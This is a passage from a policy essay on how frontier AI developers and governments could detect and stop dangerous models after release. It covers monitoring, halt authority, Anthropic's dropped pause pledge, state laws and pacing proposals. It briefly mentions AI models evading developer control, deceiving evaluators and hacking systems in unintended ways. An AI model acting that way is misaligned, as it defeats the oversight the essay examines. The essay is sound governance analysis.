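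New risks after release count for only 1.25% of the overall score under the study's weighting, so a developer could make no plans for them and still get nearly the same grade.

### What drug safety can teach

Medicine has a similar problem, because clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects. In August 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The manufacturer listed the condition as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for it to be monitored.

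By early July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition from doctors and others. Infants sometimes develop it without any vaccine, so the reports didn't prove that RotaShield was responsible. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention still recommended suspending the vaccine's use that month, less than eleven months after it was licensed, while investigators compared vaccinated and unvaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

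AI developers can learn from the authorities' decision to suspend the vaccine on suspicion and look for proof afterwards. However, the authorities were looking for a listed danger, and they might have taken longer to find a side effect that nobody had been told to watch for.

Much of the system for monitoring vaccines doesn't carry over to AI models. A doctor who treats a sick infant can find out which vaccines the child has had, but the victim of a cyberattack usually can't tell whether the attacker used a model, let alone which one. Criminals also try to hide what they are doing, while parents have no reason to hide a side effect. Investigators knew roughly how often intussusception occurred without the vaccine, but no such figure exists for many harms from AI. And a vaccine stays the same, while developers keep updating their models and customers keep connecting them to new tools, so last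 month's reports may not apply to the current system.

AI developers can act much faster than drug regulators because they can observe many uses directly and restore an older version within a day or so. They also need to act faster, since a frontier developer may replace its model several times in eleven months.

Drug safety investigations involve people outside the manufacturer, whereas an AI developer mostly investigates its own product. O'Brien and colleagues describe how AstraZeneca and two other companies paused trials of COVID-19 treatments or vaccines in 2020 after participants fell ill. In such cases the company has to inform the regulator and an independent safety board, and the board investigates and recommends whether to resume the trial.

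### Is it too late by then?

When the harm comes from a single disaster, such as an epidemic that somebody starts with a model's help, monitoring amounts to counting victims, because withdrawing the model then comes too late.

The objection is much weaker for harm that builds up. If a developer finds that a model has given a thousand people bad medical advice, changing the model won't help them, but it can protect the next million. Monitoring can also reveal preparations and failed attempts. A hundred accounts trying to get round the same safeguard is a useful warning even if none has succeeded.

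Developers can now do some of this work before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations from an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut the conversations off at a certain point and have the new model write the next reply. Researchers can search these replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour and count how often each problem occurs. After release, they make the same count on real conversations to check the prediction. The Decoder reports that OpenAI tested the method on four models and that it worked. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it has begun using the method alongside its other safety checks.

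Because the requests come from real people, the new model is less likely to recognise them as a test, and the sample is closer to ordinary use than questions written by testers. But replacing a single reply reveals little about harm that develops over the next twenty replies. The old conversations also contain only what people thought to ask an older model. If the new model can do something the older one couldn't, many of the requests that would reveal it will come only after release.

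## Who can stop a model, and what competition does to the promise

Staged release, holdbacks and withdrawal all depend on someone who can order them before the evidence is clear, and that person usually works for the company that wants to sell the model.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about it afterwards. Anthropic set up the trust to choose a majority of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. It approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers help trustees learn about a danger but don't let them stop a model. If they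 asked for a review, they could expect an answer in about a month, and Anthropic could keep using the model in the meantime.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone they name, decides whether to release a model after advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse that decision. In October 2025 OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its Safety and Security Committee could halt a release. The committee can do this even when the company's risk thresholds would permit the release, which makes this the most useful power at any of the three companies for responding to a capability surprise.

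Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is vaguer. Once a model has reached a critical level, the company's governance bodies must judge its safety case adequate before general release. A safety case is a written argument that the model is safe enough. An outsider can't tell from this rule which person would have to say no to block a release.

The burden of proof matters as much as who decides. Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. A company that stops work only when it is 90% sure of danger would continue, while one that continues only when it is 90% sure of safety would stop. These rules lead to different decisions whenever the chance of danger is between 10% and 90%, and early evidence of a surprise will often put it in that range.

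Anthropic's "strong argument" standard would put the burden of proof on the developer, but the company only recommends it to the industry. The chief executive who would judge Anthropic's own argument also answers to shareholders. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule puts the burden on whoever wants to continue, but only after the most severe alerts.

The first people to notice a problem are often junior staff. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and updates the board on these reports every quarter. But if a model does something the policy doesn't cover, there may be no breach to report. An engineer in the position of OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June would need authority to stop a run without first identifying a broken rule.

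### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise to pause alone if necessary. Williams and Freund point out that the policy had always allowed exceptions. The first version had a narrow one for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

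Version 3 removed the pledge. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but it could have done that without any policy. Appendix A now contains three promises that depend on what competitors do.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
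| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means that a model crosses the automated research threshold. A model that is extremely good at hacking but can't automate research triggers neither promise to delay.

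The two promises to delay also leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic is a few weeks ahead of four competitors, and only three of them have excellent safeguards. Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead, and not every competitor is careful, so neither promise applies. This is probably close to the normal state of the industry, given the narrow leads Amodei describes.

Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies. The promises apply only when there is "clear" or "strong" evidence, so the company is free to continue when it is unsure.

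OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

### Was dropping it a mistake?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3, acknowledges that its biggest change was moving away from the implied promise to pause. The defence of this change is that if a careful company stops while its competitors continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky also thought sufficient regulation was unlikely, so Anthropic couldn't count on a government to make its competitors stop too.

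Williams and Freund consider three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept the pledge and fallen behind when the time came. It could have kept the pledge and used the exit, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the pledge and explained why. They prefer the last, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

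That argument would be stronger if Anthropic had had nothing else it could promise. Williams and Freund themselves suggest commitments it could have kept whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability level.

The critics' best point is that a pause would have given governments a credible sign that the danger is serious, because the company would have stopped selling its best product. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptably high while defending the release won't have the same effect. They also complain that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding, and other companies may now weaken their own promises without adding anything like Risk Reports. Williams and Freund worry less than most about the lost pledge because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

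Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run and halted general releases, though no pledge required it to. This supports Karnofsky's side. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But Anthropic chose the timing and length itself. It waited 14 days, less than Amodei recommends, and the same report attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq earlier that month.

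### Why a surprise makes a promise harder to keep

Suppose a company promises to pause if it discovers a serious danger. It thinks there is a 10% chance of this, and a pause would cost it 100, so the promise has an expected cost of 10. If the promise brings in goodwill worth 20, it is worth making, and the company may be entirely sincere. But if the danger appears, the company already has the goodwill, and keeping the promise now costs 100. Economists call a plan like this time-inconsistent, because whoever made it has a reason to abandon it when it is time to carry it out.

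The company can keep the promise, break it or rewrite it. Let C be the loss from keeping it, R the loss if outsiders catch the company breaking it, d the chance that they do, and W the loss from rewriting it instead. A company that cares only about these losses keeps its promise when C is less than both W and d × R, the expected loss from breaking it. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Keep (C) | Break (d × R) | Rewrite (W) | Cheapest choice |
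|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | 100 | 50% × 60 = 30 | 15 | Rewrite |
| Evaluators inside the company see nearly everything | 100 | 90% × 60 = 54 | 15 | Rewrite |
| Evaluators, and no quick way to change the promise | 100 | 90% × 60 = 54 | Unavailable | Break |
| Evaluators, no quick changes, and an added penalty of 60 | 100 | 90% × 120 = 108 | Unavailable | Keep |
| Voluntary promise, but competitors pause too | 10 | 50% × 60 = 30 | 15 | Keep |

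Real companies employ people who care about more than these costs, so the table is too pessimistic a prediction. But it shows why catching a company breaking its promise isn't enough if the company can simply change the promise. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If any weakening took effect only after, say, 90 days, rewriting the policy would be much less useful in an emergency, and the delay would do almost no harm the rest of the time.

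A capability surprise can also raise C, because an unexpectedly powerful model is often worth more to customers. The company then has the most to lose by holding back the model that most needs to be held back.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators mainly raise the chance that outsiders find out what a company is doing. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

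OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research tests models for deception, METR evaluates what they can do, Transluce builds tools for examining their behaviour, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within an agreed scope.

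An agreed scope is a reasonable way to divide the work on known dangers, but for unknown ones it has the same weakness as a list of thresholds, because somebody has to decide in advance where the evaluators should look. METR's broader access at Anthropic is better suited to surprises because its staff can come across things nobody asked them to investigate. A publication delay could also matter a great deal if the finding concerns a model that customers are already using.

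None of these announcements gives an evaluator the power to stop a model. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. David Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank examiners have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. He is right about formal power but understates the effect of publicity, since an investor, a customer or an attorney general can act on an evaluator's damaging report.

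Independence also depends on money, because an evaluator that needs a lab to invite it back has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic's policy bars formal reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, and rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies.

### What four sets of rules require

Law can make a promise more expensive to break and harder to rewrite. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) lists the deadlines for New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the audit requirement in Illinois.

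| Rules | In effect | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | Report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

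California's law covers some dangers that nobody has listed, but its definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than it first appears. The deaths or damage must result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The last of these is broad and would cover many strange behaviours. But a criminal who uses a model to break into hospitals, directing it at every step, doesn't obviously fit any of them.

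SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, which makes quiet changes harder.

New York's shorter deadline, like the others, helps only once a company knows about an incident. OpenAI went public within about a day of discovering that its agents were connected to the break-in at Hugging Face, so even a 72-hour limit would have changed little. The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue, so the fine alone won't persuade any of them to give up a product launch.

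Illinois adds an auditor, who could catch failures like Anthropic's missing contractor filters. But if the auditor only compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework, the auditor can miss a danger that the framework omits.

The EU code goes furthest on this point. Companies that sign it must assess four named risks, which are cyberattack, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and must have a process for identifying other systemic risks. Its reporting duties depend largely on the harm, such as a death or serious damage to infrastructure, so they can apply regardless of which model ability caused it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but that power does little about a model that never leaves an American company's own computers.

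Liability depends less on lists, because a company can owe victims compensation for failing to take reasonable care even if no statute named the danger. Amodei wants to keep that liability alongside new regulation, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doesn't think liability is enough by itself. Liability is weakest for surprises that a court would consider unforeseeable, and for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

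### Slowing down together

If every competitor pauses, each loses much less by pausing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the details. The last column covers how each principle would deal with a surprise.

| Principle | What it would involve | Would it cover a danger nobody listed? |
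|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess every frontier model when training or internal use begins | Partly: every model triggers it, but the assessors still have to think of the danger |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed testers examine biology, hacking, loss of control and national security; government can block a release or a training run | Only if the tests happen to reveal it |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check safety practices | Yes, if they can look beyond an agreed list |
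| Speed limit | New models wait before helping to build their successors | Yes, for as long as the wait lasts |
| Pacing the frontier | An agency blocks models that reach capability thresholds without matching safeguards | No, unless a threshold happens to capture it |

Parekh describes testing combined with pacing as close to a licence to train. It would give somebody outside the company the power to stop a model, a power none of the evaluators has. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. That concern is fair after the Commerce Department's sudden suspension of Fable 5, but a process that requires officials to prove a named danger would be slow to respond to an unfamiliar danger.

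Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that if Anthropic really faced a collective action problem, it should push harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals largely answer them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doesn't trust the company he considers the race's current winner to design the remedy. An outside agency would also partly meet this objection, provided the industry didn't write the agency's rules.

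On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that they proposed no role for government and no means of enforcement. Without enforcement, each company would have to trust its competitors to stop, and would have a reason to rewrite the agreement as soon as it doubted them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, has the same weakness. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.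 This provision is well suited to surprises because it covers what a model does, so no one has to predict how the model will do it.

But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. Amodei writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluation. Judging by Mascellino's account, Amodei's description is a little generous, since a company could satisfy the third layer with an auditor who visits occasionally. The board committee may be more important, because it would receive the auditors' reports directly and make sure the company fixed what they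 found. It would be stronger still if it had an explicit power to halt a model.

Even supporters of a slowdown haven't settled what they want. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" would involve, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody works out the mechanisms first. Starting that work after a surprise would be a bad idea, because legislators would be rushing to write rules about the danger that had just frightened them.

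An American agreement also leaves out China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he also wants coordination with China on safety. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could be useful long before the two countries agree to limit the pace of AI development, because one government can warn the other about a dangerous model without either promising to slow down.
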